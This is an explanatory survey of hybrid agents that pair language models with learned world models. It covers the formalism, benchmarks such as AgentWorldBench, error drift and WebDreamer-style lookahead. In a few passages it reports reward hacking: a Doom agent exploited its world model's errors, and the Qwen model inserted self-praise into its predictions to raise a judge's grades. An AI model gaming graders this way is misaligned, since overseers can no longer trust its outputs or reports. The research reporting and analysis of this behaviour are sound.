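# Hybrid agents that pair language models with learned world models

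## What a world model is and how one can be joined to a language model

A world model predicts what is likely to happen next in an environment, given what has happened so far and an action an agent might take. Researchers have built world models for robots and game-playing programs for decades. More recently, they have begun attaching them to language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models now also work as agents that click through websites and use software on someone's behalf. An agent that pairs a language model with a learned world model is called a hybrid agent. The two models may be separate networks, or one network may have learned both jobs.

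A world model lets an agent try out actions before taking them, which helps because some actions cannot be undone and practice in the real world is slow and expensive. It also raises a safety question, because an agent could use its foresight to avoid harm or to pursue a bad goal more competently.

### Policies, world models and the "buy" button

Suppose someone asks an agent to order a kettle for under $40, and the agent has reached a product page with a "buy" button. The text and buttons on the page are the agent's observation. The state is everything that determines what happens next, including facts the page does not show, such as whether the warehouse has any kettles left, the stored card has expired, or the delivery address is out of date. Clicking "buy", scrolling down and going back are all actions.

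Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes $s_t$, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the state, observation and action at step $t$. The history is the full record of what the agent has seen and done, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. With $g$ for the task, the two parts of a hybrid agent are then two mappings:

- Policy: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$
- World model: $o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$

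The policy takes the history and the task and gives a probability to each possible next action. The world model takes the history and a proposed action and gives a probability to each possible next observation: an order confirmation, say, or a notice that the kettle is out of stock. ($\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts.)

The task $g$ appears only in the policy. A shop responds to a click in the same way whatever the shopper wants, so the world model can usually omit the task, though Zhu allows for including it where the task description carries information about the environment. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, counts this separation as a main advantage because an agent can reuse its world model for a new task by changing only the goal. But the separation also means that a world model cannot choose anything by itself. It may predict confirmation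 pages for a $38 kettle and a $380 one, but it does not rank the first above the second. A further component, the scorer, rates how good each predicted outcome is for the task.

Why condition on the whole history, and not just on the current page? Because the state is partly hidden and the history holds clues to it. For a single fixed environment, Zhu's formula for the ideal prediction comes down to a sum over the possible hidden states, with $s$ for the state before the action and $s'$ for the state after it:

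$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s} \sum_{s'} p(s \mid h_t)\; p(s' \mid s, a_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid s').$$

From left to right, the three factors represent guessing the hidden state from the history, predicting how the action would change it, and predicting what the agent would then see. For example, if the history makes it 80% likely that the kettle is in stock, and the shop confirms 95% of orders for items in stock and none for the rest, the model should give a confirmation page a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A learned world model seldom computes these factors separately. Instead, its developers train it to give high probability to the observations that actually followed. The formula is still useful as a list of what can go wrong, since a model may misjudge the hidden state, the effect of the action, or what the page will display.

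In text environments, the same mappings take the form of a conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) set up an agent that reads the record so far and writes a line of reasoning and an action. A second language model then reads the record and the new action, and writes the environment's reply and a 0 or 1 indicating whether the task is complete. A language model in this second role is called a language world model. One test environment in the study is a simulated shopping site. Another is a set of household rooms, where a closed drawer may contain something the text never mentions. In the household environment, the researchers give the world model, but not the agent, a full description of the starting situation.

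### Explicit and implicit world models

Oh distinguishes between explicit and implicit world models. An explicit world model has its own transition function, which can take a history and a proposed click and return a predicted page without any agent having to act. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge inside a network that does some other job, with no separate component to query. For example, a policy that reliably avoids clicking "buy" when the card has expired has presumably learned something about what happens to such orders, but nobody can query it for a forecast. Zhu notes that acting well often requires implicit knowledge of this kind, and there is even a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.

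Language models have broad predictive knowledge in their weights because their training text is full of accounts of what people did and what happened as a result. Unlike most policies, a language model can also produce a forecast when prompted, and the same weights then serve as an explicit world model. Zhu warns, however, that a network can write plausible sequences without having accurately learned the effects of actions, particularly for unfamiliar actions or over many steps. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the partial world models of current agents as scattered across prompts, weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

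*Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses these terms differently. It calls a simulator "explicit" if people programmed it by hand and "implicit" if a neural network learned it. A neural network that predicts the next web page on request is therefore explicit in Oh's usage but implicit in this paper's. Oh's usage is more useful for hybrid agents, because what a developer can do with a world model depends mostly on whether it can be queried.

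### A contested term

People also disagree about what "world model" means, and Zhu calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start a company on the idea, gave a definition close to Zhu's. He described a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. LeCun has also complained that the term is becoming a buzzword. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes a podcast remark that what matters is an agent's ability to "predict the consequences of its own actions."

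In World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), the start-up's founder, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, describes world models as learning "the statistical structure of space and time", such as how light falls on a surface. The essay sorts them by output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce a physically faithful state that programs can compute with, and planners produce actions from an observation and a goal. In the notation above, a planner in Li's sense is a policy, not a world model.

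A quick way to tell the senses of "world model" apart is to check whether the model takes the action as an input. Many video generators predict the next frame from earlier frames alone, $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)$, and Zhu points out that such a model averages over the actions people took in its training footage. A model trained on screen recordings without the clicks will predict what usually follows a product page, but not what follows from clicking "buy", which is what the agent needs to know. LeCun's sense, which includes the action, is therefore the relevant one for hybrid agents, whether or not he is right that language models should be replaced altogether.

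### Ancestry in reinforcement learning

The basic designs come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In 1991 Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* described an agent that learns a model of its actions' effects and plans with it in the background, while its moment-to-moment behaviour stays purely reactive. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) revived the idea for neural networks and traced it to Schmidhuber's work of 1990. Its controller for a car-racing game had only 867 adjustable parameters, because most of the agent's complexity was in the world model, which had several million. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which searched through imagined moves using a model it had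 learned. Without being given the rules of Go, chess or shogi, it matched AlphaZero, a superhuman program that had them. Its model predicted only rewards, good moves and likely winners, and did not have to reconstruct the board. The Dreamer systems returned to learning from imagined experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play to collect diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the real game during training.

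MuZero and DreamerV3 use their models at different times. MuZero searches before every move, with 800 simulations in the board games and 50 in Atari games. DreamerV3 uses its world model to train the policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps, and then acts without first predicting the results of several candidate actions. But a fully trained MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut it to a single simulation per move. They suggest that the policy had by then absorbed the benefits of search.

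Ha and Schmidhuber also ran into the main weakness of this approach, which is that an agent can score well inside a world model by exploiting the model's errors instead of learning the task. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In some early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made half-formed fireballs vanish. None of these worked in the real game. To fix this, they made the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, agents averaged 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 for random play. At 1.15, they averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 that counted as solving the task.

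### Four ways to make the join

The most direct arrangement is to consult a simulator before acting. The policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, a scorer $V_g$ rates the predictions, and the agent takes the winner:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a)}\left[V_g(o)\right].$$

This is lookahead with a planning horizon of one step. For a longer horizon, the agent generates a rollout, a chain of actions and predicted results in which each prediction feeds the next. It usually carries out only the first action of the best chain, then plans again from the actual result. WebDreamer, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, works this way on websites, using a language model to describe in words what each candidate click would do. One drawback is the computation required, since simulating five candidates three steps ahead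 takes at least fifteen predictions before a single click. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) identifies another risk, a mismatch between the simulator and the policy.

A developer can also run the simulation during training. The world model then replaces the shop, and the agent practises on thousands of simulated kettles. Li and colleagues use a language world model both to produce synthetic records for an agent to learn from and to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. The finished agent need not include a simulator, but it may keep habits it learned from the simulator's errors, as the Doom agent did.

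Or there may be no second network. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g),$$

so a model of what the agent does and what happens next is a policy multiplied by a world model. As Zhu observes, a language model that learns to continue written records of task, observation, action, observation, action is learning both factors with the ordinary next-word objective. *Internalizing the Future* proposes a training method of this sort, which builds the planning into the policy. Dreamer 4 also keeps both roles in one network, though with a partition. The part that chooses actions can read the part that predicts, but not the other way round, so the predictions respond to actions and not to the current task.

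Finally, the predictions can serve as a safety check. Like lookahead, a predictive guardrail uses the world model to predict what an action such as a click would do. It then rates the predicted result for harm instead of usefulness, and issues a warning or blocks the action instead of choosing one. For example, if the predicted page shows a non-refundable charge of $380, the guardrail blocks the click. Li and colleagues test a related method, in which an agent verifies an irreversible action in the world model before committing to it.

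### The risk question

LeCun holds that today's language-model agents have none of this foresight. His lecture slides, which French Tech Journal (2026) posted, describe them as mapping states straight to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting consequences is the only way to build a reliable agent. Sceptics about AI danger can take this as reassurance that language models lack the world model needed for dangerous agency, which means competently pursuing, over many steps, goals that people did not intend, in a way they would find hard to stop. If the sceptics are right, a hybrid agent might supply the missing world model, but if language models already have enough of a world model in their weights, there is little basis for the reassurance.

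## How a language model predicts what an environment will do next

Researchers can measure how much of a world model a language model has, at least for environments that return text. They stop a recording of an agent just after an action, have the model write what the environment will return, and compare that prediction with what the environment actually returned. This is usually called next-state prediction, although strictly the model predicts the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, because the recording contains only what the agent saw.

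### One prediction, from prompt to score

Alibaba's Qwen team trained two language world models to imitate seven kinds of environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) prints one of their prompts, which is for a Linux terminal, where an agent types commands and reads the output. The prompt starts with an instruction to behave as a terminal and a list of the keystrokes an agent may send. Next is the initial state, which includes the operating system, installed software, free disk space and current folder, followed by a few example commands with their output. An optional instruction can add a condition, such as a nearly full disk that makes a large installation fail. The prompt ends with the history $h_t$ and the new action $a_t$.

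The model reasons before it predicts the output. In one case, the action was `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which requests data from a server on the same machine and passes the reply to a second program for formatting. The model reasoned that the machine lacked the software to run the server, so the server had never started and could not reply. Because the `-s` flag stops `curl` from printing an error, the model predicted the error message that the second program prints when it receives empty input. A model that had only learned what usually follows such a command would probably have predicted formatted data.

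Li and colleagues then compare the prediction with the recording, mostly by exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if it reproduces both the real response and the signal showing whether the task is complete. This is fair in ALFWorld, their household environment, where picking up a pillow produces a stock sentence. It is less fair in TextWorld, a text adventure whose wording varies. When an agent examined a door there, the real response was "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the world model predicted that the door "looks well-built". Exact match counts this as an error, though the difference doesn't affect the game.

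Looser measures can instead score wrong predictions too highly. StableToolBench is a collection of recorded requests to online services, including one for the codes of Japanese banks. The world model returned a list in the right format, but it made up the banks and gave them codes such as 01234567. A measure of word overlap would still give this list some credit.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses another language model as a judge. The judge receives both the real and predicted responses and grades the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Its instructions allow for unpredictable details. File contents must match exactly, but a simulated process number of 42731 is as good as the real 18204, since no simulator could predict the real number.

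### Whole states, changes and programs

A world model can write out the whole next state or only what changes. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by giving GPT-4 the rules of a small text game and its current state, as a structured list of objects and their properties. With rules written by people, GPT-4 was right 59.9% of the time with full states and 51.6% with changes only when the action had an effect. When nothing changed, listing only changes was more accurate (73.9% against 63.5%), presumably because copying out unchanged objects can introduce errors. But with rules written by a language model, the two forms were about equal for actions that had an effect, so full states have no dependable advantage for those actions.

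Web pages are much longer than these game states, so predicting a full page takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore often replace the page's code with its accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the text, links and buttons. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shortens the output further by predicting only the items in the tree that a click adds, removes or alters. An earlier web system, WMA, described the changes in ordinary sentences, which are easy for a scorer to read but hard for a program to check against the real page. For phones, the Qwen team's models write the next screen as HTML that a browser can display, such as a checkout page after a tap on "Buy Now".

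A language model can also write code in advance that the agent runs to compute the next state. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four Atari games, using logged transitions in which each state lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Most transitions show only routine movement, so a formula selected those in which something happened, such as a collision or the appearance of an enemy. The language model received these in compressed form, with a file describing the game's objects, controls and fixed layout, and wrote candidate Python programs. *Mind-Studio* kept the program that was most accurate on transitions held back for testing.

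Dong and colleagues then held one action for 8 frames (16 in the skiing game) and counted a prediction as correct only if the program and the real game put the player on the same pixel. When the Qwen3-Coder model chose the moves in the shooting game *Assault*, the program correctly predicted the player's position for about 95% of the chosen actions, compared with about 3% for a language model that predicted positions directly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze of ladders and ropes, the figures were 49% and 2%. Better predictions did not reliably improve play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent reached five of eight subgoals whichever source of predictions it used. Dong and colleagues also point out that their programs are deterministic, so they cannot represent enemies that move at random.

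*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a starker contrast in a small test environment. An agent that used generated code to look three steps ahead scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. Without any model it scored 5.0. When it used a language model's predictions to look two steps ahead, it scored 0 and took 86 seconds to plan instead of 0.03. Formatting may explain some of the low score, because the system treated any reply it could not parse as "nothing happens". Still, code looks like the better choice where an environment's rules fit into a program, as they do for a household game, though nobody has a short program that predicts what a search engine will return.

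### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The easiest way to get a language world model is to prompt an existing language model, preferably with examples. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, Li and colleagues found that three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's exact-match rate from 57% to 73% and GPT-5's from 13% to 49%. GPT-5 probably picked up the simulator's wording from the examples, since three are unlikely to teach it much science. If so, low scores without examples understate how well a model can predict the effects of an action.

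A developer can also look up relevant facts for each prediction. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a system that retrieves real past transitions, along with rules drawn from earlier mistakes. The system predicted more accurately than the alternatives with each of three language models, without changing their weights. Making the prompt longer may not work. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) argues that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for any prompt, so a fixed summary can omit the fact that decides the outcome and include many irrelevant ones.

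Fine-tuning means further training on recorded interactions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o act as the agent and recorded 40,000 runs in each of ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 in WebShop, the simulated shopping site. They kept the failed runs too, since a world model needs to know what happens after a bad action. They then trained small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to write the environment's side of each conversation. The objective is the ordinary next-word one, applied to the environment's responses:

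$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

This objective pays no special attention to the words that matter. A model can improve its average by getting the menus and boilerplate right while still getting the price wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of predictions for the same history and action, and a program compares each with the recorded outcome to give it a reward $R_i$. Training then makes a prediction more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

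$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

For web pages, the reward is the F1 score, which balances how many of the predicted changes are real against how many of the real changes the model predicted. Suppose a click changes six items and the model predicts four changes, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/6, so the reward is

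$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 + 0.5} = 0.6.$$

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, then trained it with reinforcement learning. On text games, the reinforcement learning raised its prediction accuracy from 33% to 63%, close to GPT-4's 65%. Most of the gain came from recognising when an action would change nothing, where accuracy rose from 39% to 84%. For actions that had an effect, accuracy rose only from 24% to 34%, compared with GPT-4's 52%.

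On web pages, the average F1 score rose from 50% to 65%. A web agent then used both versions of the world model for lookahead, and its success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 12.1% to 14.3%. Prediction improved by 15 points but task success by only about two, so a large gain in a world model's accuracy may produce only a small gain in an agent's performance.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* combines these methods, with far more data. Its seven domains are terminals, software engineering, web search, tools that agents call through a standard interface called MCP, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The training has three stages:

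1. **Continued pre-training.** The model learns from recorded interactions, and from texts on subjects such as law and medicine that it needs in order to imitate specialised systems. The team's collection ran to more than ten million interactions in all. Many tool responses simply repeat the request, so the training objective counts only 5% of the text in the plainest echoes.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to reason before predicting, from 7,094 examples. A general reasoning model wrote three attempts at each, and a judge selected the best and discarded weak ones.
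3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises on about 92,000 recorded interactions. A judge's grades supply nine-tenths of the reward, and programs that check for a definite right answer supply the rest.

During the third stage, the model began to exploit errors in the judge's grading, much as the Doom agent of 2018 had exploited errors in its world model. It added praise for itself to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had completed with "all fields correctly populated", and its grades went up. In response, the Qwen team gave no credit for praise where the judge required an exact match, showed the judge only the prediction and not the reasoning, and relied on the program checks as a fixed reference.

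The team also tried the third stage with terminal data alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points on terminals, but also by 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on MCP tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* interprets this as general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. That may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is quick for learning anything new about search engines. The training may mostly have taught the model to use what it already knew, or to write in a way the judge liked. (The team uses its models as practice environments for other agents too, and finds that learning to predict is good preparation for acting.)

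### From GPT-4 to AgentWorldBench

Wang and colleagues ran the first systematic test, using 2,954 transitions from 31 text games on everyday and scientific themes. The 59.9% above was GPT-4's best result for actions that had an effect. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of actions, but at most 49.7% of the changes the environment then makes by itself. For example, if the agent turns on a tap, GPT-4 would usually record that the tap was on, but it might omit that the cup underneath fills with water. On a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst, four of the researchers averaged 80%, compared with GPT-4's 49%. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet reliable simulators.

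That 2024 result came from a model with no training for the task. Li and colleagues show how much such training matters. In this table, "best prompted" is the highest score among seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, when given three examples. "Fine-tuned" is Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The last column gives the consistency ratio, which the next part explains.

| Environment | Best prompted | Fine-tuned | Consistency ratio |
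|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure game) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (shopping site) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (online services) | 0.0% | 48.9% | n/a |

The top two rows, ALFWorld and SciWorld, make the world model look better at prediction than it is, because it is given the full starting description. In one household, that description lists a mug inside the closed cabinet 3, so the model can largely look up what an agent will see on opening the cabinet. A developer who builds a simulated household can supply such a description, but an agent on somebody else's website has nothing like it, so WebShop and StableToolBench better indicate how well a world model would predict there.

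More training data helps most in open-ended environments. Accuracy in the three games levelled off at around 20,000 recorded runs, but it kept improving up to about 70,000 in WebShop and was still rising at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. Model size also matters more in open-ended environments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is large enough to capture the main rules of the games, but not the variety of a shop or an online service.

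The broadest comparison is AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team built from 2,170 moments in the real work of strong agents. The larger of the team's two trained models scored highest, with 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 58.25 without special training as a world model. These scores are averages of a judge's grades, not percentages of correct predictions. World-model training raised the larger model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 and the smaller model's by more, from 47.73 to 56.39.

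Search was the hardest domain for every model. The best score there was 37.82, compared with 68.49 for software engineering and 70.10 for MCP tools. This makes sense because a model can often work out what a piece of code will do, but it can't deduce which pages a search engine currently indexes.

A few months later, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improved on these scores without any training. The team used recorded interactions to build a reference book for each environment, listing its commands, observed responses and apparent rules. A language-model agent consults the book before each prediction and keeps a record of what has changed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the terminal score from 55.8 to 65.4 and the web score from 54.2 to 59.6. The Qwen team's scores were 57.7 and 51.0. An ablation on terminals suggests that the observed responses helped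 more than the general rules. Adding only the rules to a bare list of commands did not help.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that plans ahead needs a chain of correct predictions. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ steps in a row are all right is $p^n$. With the 79% accuracy on WebShop, that gives

$$0.79^5 \approx 0.31,$$

so only about 31% of five-step rollouts would be exact, and about 9% of ten-step ones. Wang and colleagues did this sum for GPT-4 and got less than 1% after ten steps.

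Rollouts could be less accurate than one-step accuracy suggests, because researchers measure one-step accuracy with the true history in the prompt, while in a rollout the history fills up with the model's own earlier predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that a planner may exploit the model's errors, as the Doom agent did.

To find out what happens in practice, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt each task twice. It works once in the real environment and once inside the world model, and the researchers then replay the second set of actions in reality. The consistency ratio is

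$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate in reality}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the agent did as well with simulated responses as with real ones. Across seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 for ALFWorld and 0.67 for WebShop. For TextWorld it was 0.92, even though 70.6% accuracy per step implies that only about 3% of ten-step rollouts are exact.

The main reason is that many mismatches don't affect the task. The replay uses only the agent's actions, and the real environment supplies the true responses. If the world model describes a door in the wrong words, the agent unlocks it anyway. If a simulated results page includes the right shirt among several imaginary ones, the agent clicks on the right shirt. Errors also tend to cluster at difficult moments, such as a product search, rather than occur independently, so other rollouts or parts of rollouts are nearly error-free.

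Another, less reassuring reason is that the ratio compares totals, so a world model can look fairly dependable on average while being a poor guide to any particular task. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same WebShop world model with a small agent, Qwen3-8B, on 200 tasks. The agent solved 29 in reality and 24 on replay, for a ratio of 0.83. It solved only 10 tasks both ways, and the other 14 successes on replay were tasks it had failed in reality. Counting only the 10 shared successes gives a pairwise ratio of 10/29, or 0.345. For the stronger agents GPT-4o and GPT-5, the pairwise ratios were 0.76 and 0.73.

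### Measuring what the agent would do

Text similarity is the wrong thing to measure if harmless errors lower the score and harmful ones barely change it. Huang and colleagues demonstrate this by removing irrelevant items from one version of real responses and the item the agent was about to use from another. Word overlap rated the version without the crucial item as the better copy, at 0.96 against 0.80, because it had lost less text. GPT-4o, judging content, also wrongly rated that version higher, at 0.82 against 0.47. AgentWorldBench's results therefore call for some caution, because its judge also grades a response's content and not its effect on the agent.

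They propose asking whether the agent would do the same thing next. Take the action $a^*$ that the agent really took after seeing the true response $o_{t+1}$. A fixed reference model says how likely that action is after the true response and after the predicted one, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$. With $\bar{\ell}$ for the average log-probability per word fragment, the reward is

$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h_t, a_t, \hat{o}_{t+1}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})\,\right|.$$

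The reward is highest, at zero, when the prediction makes the action exactly as likely as the real response does. It falls if the prediction hides the right product or makes it too obvious. In the damage test, after rescaling, the harmless version scored 0.76 and the harmful one scored 0.10.

Training with this reward raised the small agent's pairwise ratio on WebShop from 0.345 to 0.483 and GPT-4o's from 0.76 to 0.84, while GPT-5's barely changed. Exact match, the usual measure, also barely changed, going from 79.05% to 79.19%. The new training made simulators less lenient as well. One very weak agent appeared to solve 85 of 200 TextWorld tasks inside the original world model, but all 85 were failures in the real environment. Inside the world model trained with the new reward, it appeared to solve 19. The evidence is thin, since the researchers trained each version only once and the size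 of the gain depended on the reference model.

*MemWM* (2026) scores predictions by comparing the facts they state about the world, and ignores the wording. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds its training material around what the agent reports being unsure of, rather than around reproducing the environment's response. Agents trained this way did better than those given ordinary next-observation training, although all the agents trained were from the Qwen family. For a hybrid agent, the most informative test is probably to check, task by task, whether actions that worked in the simulation also work in the real environment.

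### Drift, and how to limit it

A rollout drifts when the simulated situation moves steadily away from the real one. In WebShop, Li and colleagues attribute most of the drift to the search results, which are too varied for the world model to reproduce. Once the model has invented a page of products, every later click concerns products that may not exist. When they started the rollout from real search results instead, the GPT-4o agent's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the world model had evidently learned well enough how the shop works, apart from which products it lists.

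Drift also depends on which agent is acting. Li and colleagues trained their world models on GPT-4o's behaviour, and weaker agents did things that GPT-4o seldom does. GPT-4o-mini's ratio on WebShop was only 0.16. In SciWorld, its ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the training data came from four different agents instead of one.

Another kind of drift comes from changes that leave no trace in the text. Long and colleagues give the example of deleting a file called `report.txt`. The terminal prints nothing, but an attempt to read the file many steps later must fail. Because no message in the conversation says that the file is gone, the model has to infer this and remember it. Their system therefore records the state separately.

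Plain prompting can go badly wrong, even with a strong recent model. With GPT-5.6 Sol simulating ALFWorld, the agent succeeded at 97% of tasks inside the simulation, but only 3% when its actions were replayed in the real environment. An agent that worked in the real environment from the start succeeded at 93%. In one case the agent used the command `put`, which ALFWorld does not recognise. The real game would have done nothing, but the simulator reported that the object was in place, and everything it wrote afterwards was consistent with that mistake. With the reference book and the state record, replay success was 85%.

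GPT-5.6 Sol lacked knowledge of this environment's particular rules, which general training does not guarantee, but the 3% does not show that it has no world model. It predicted that putting a box on a table would work, as it would in an actual room, but the action did not work in the game.

Some researchers try to avoid chaining separate predictions. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), a model predicts the effects of a whole sequence of actions in one structured text, so no predicted state becomes the input to a new call. This method did best over longer horizons. But it cannot supply missing facts about the environment, so an agent still needs real observations to learn them. The agent can easily check its prediction for a search by running it, because a search changes nothing in the shop, but checking its prediction for the "buy" button this way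 would mean buying the kettle.

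## How web agents choose actions by simulating them first

Many actions on the web are unsafe for an agent to try out. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that many actions on a site such as Amazon change more than the page on the screen, including placing an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Both groups built web agents that use lookahead to avoid such mistakes.

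### Why trial and error fails on live sites

The main alternative to prediction is tree search. The agent takes an action on the live site, scores the page it reaches, and either continues from there or returns to an earlier page and tries something else. Returning is the hard part, because the browser's back button shows the earlier page but does not undo actions such as placing an order.

In the tree search that Gu and colleagues used for comparison, the agent records which actions led to each page. To return to a page, it resets the website to its starting state and repeats those actions. Researchers can reset a copy of a shop on their own server, but they can't reset a live site such as Amazon, so Gu and colleagues could run tree search on only one of their three benchmarks.

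### WebDreamer's loop

Their own system, WebDreamer, does the exploring in a world model. In its main version, GPT-4o fills every role, each with a different prompt. For each action, the agent goes through five steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at a screenshot in which every clickable item has a number, and proposes several actions.
2. A second prompt removes the proposals that are unlikely to help. If one action is clearly right, it can keep only that one.
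3. The world model describes in words what each remaining action would change on the page.
4. The scorer reads each description and gives it 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 otherwise. The agent simulates and scores each action several times and averages the results.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page, and starts again.

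The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished, runs out of steps, or keeps repeating an action. To look more than one step ahead, the agent uses another prompt to propose a next action on the predicted page, and the world model predicts the result of that action.

Let $A'_t$ be the actions left after filtering, and $\tau_i(a)$ the $i$-th of $N$ rollouts that begin with action $a$. The agent chooses

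$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{score}\big(\tau_i(a)\big), \qquad \mathrm{score} \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}.$$

This loop, in which the agent plans a few steps, takes only the first and then plans again, is called model predictive control. Engineers have long used it to run industrial plants. Because each new plan starts from a real observation, prediction errors do not build up from one decision to the next. But the correction comes only after the agent has acted, which is too late to stop a mistaken order from going through.

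Suppose an agent has to buy a kettle for under $40. It is on a product page where the one-litre kettle costs $38, but the shop has preselected the two-litre one at $52. Three actions remain after filtering, and the agent simulates each of them four times. The scores in this example are invented.

| Action | Predicted result | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Buy now" | Order confirmed, at $52 in three simulations and $38 in one | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
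| Select "1 litre" | Price changes to $38 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go back to the results | List of other kettles | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 |

The agent selects the smaller kettle, although "Buy now" is the only action that could finish the task at once. It then receives the real page, which shows a price of $38, and repeats the loop. This time "Buy now" should score close to 1. But if the world model had failed to account for the preselected size in three out of four simulations, "Buy now" would have averaged 0.75 and the agent would have bought the wrong kettle.

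WebDreamer has some protection against such errors. The scorer's prompt includes a warning that predictions may not match the real site, with an instruction to treat unreasonable ones as probable failures. This should catch absurd predictions better than plausible but wrong ones, especially when the same model makes and scores the predictions.

### How much WebDreamer gained

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on three benchmarks, with the agent simulating one step ahead. VisualWebArena uses copies of a classifieds site, a shop and a discussion forum, and its tasks require looking at images. Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live use real websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed. Dreamer-7B is a smaller world model the researchers trained to replace GPT-4o in the simulation step.

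| Benchmark | Tasks | No lookahead | WebDreamer, GPT-4o | WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6 | 23.6 | 21.9 | 26.2 |
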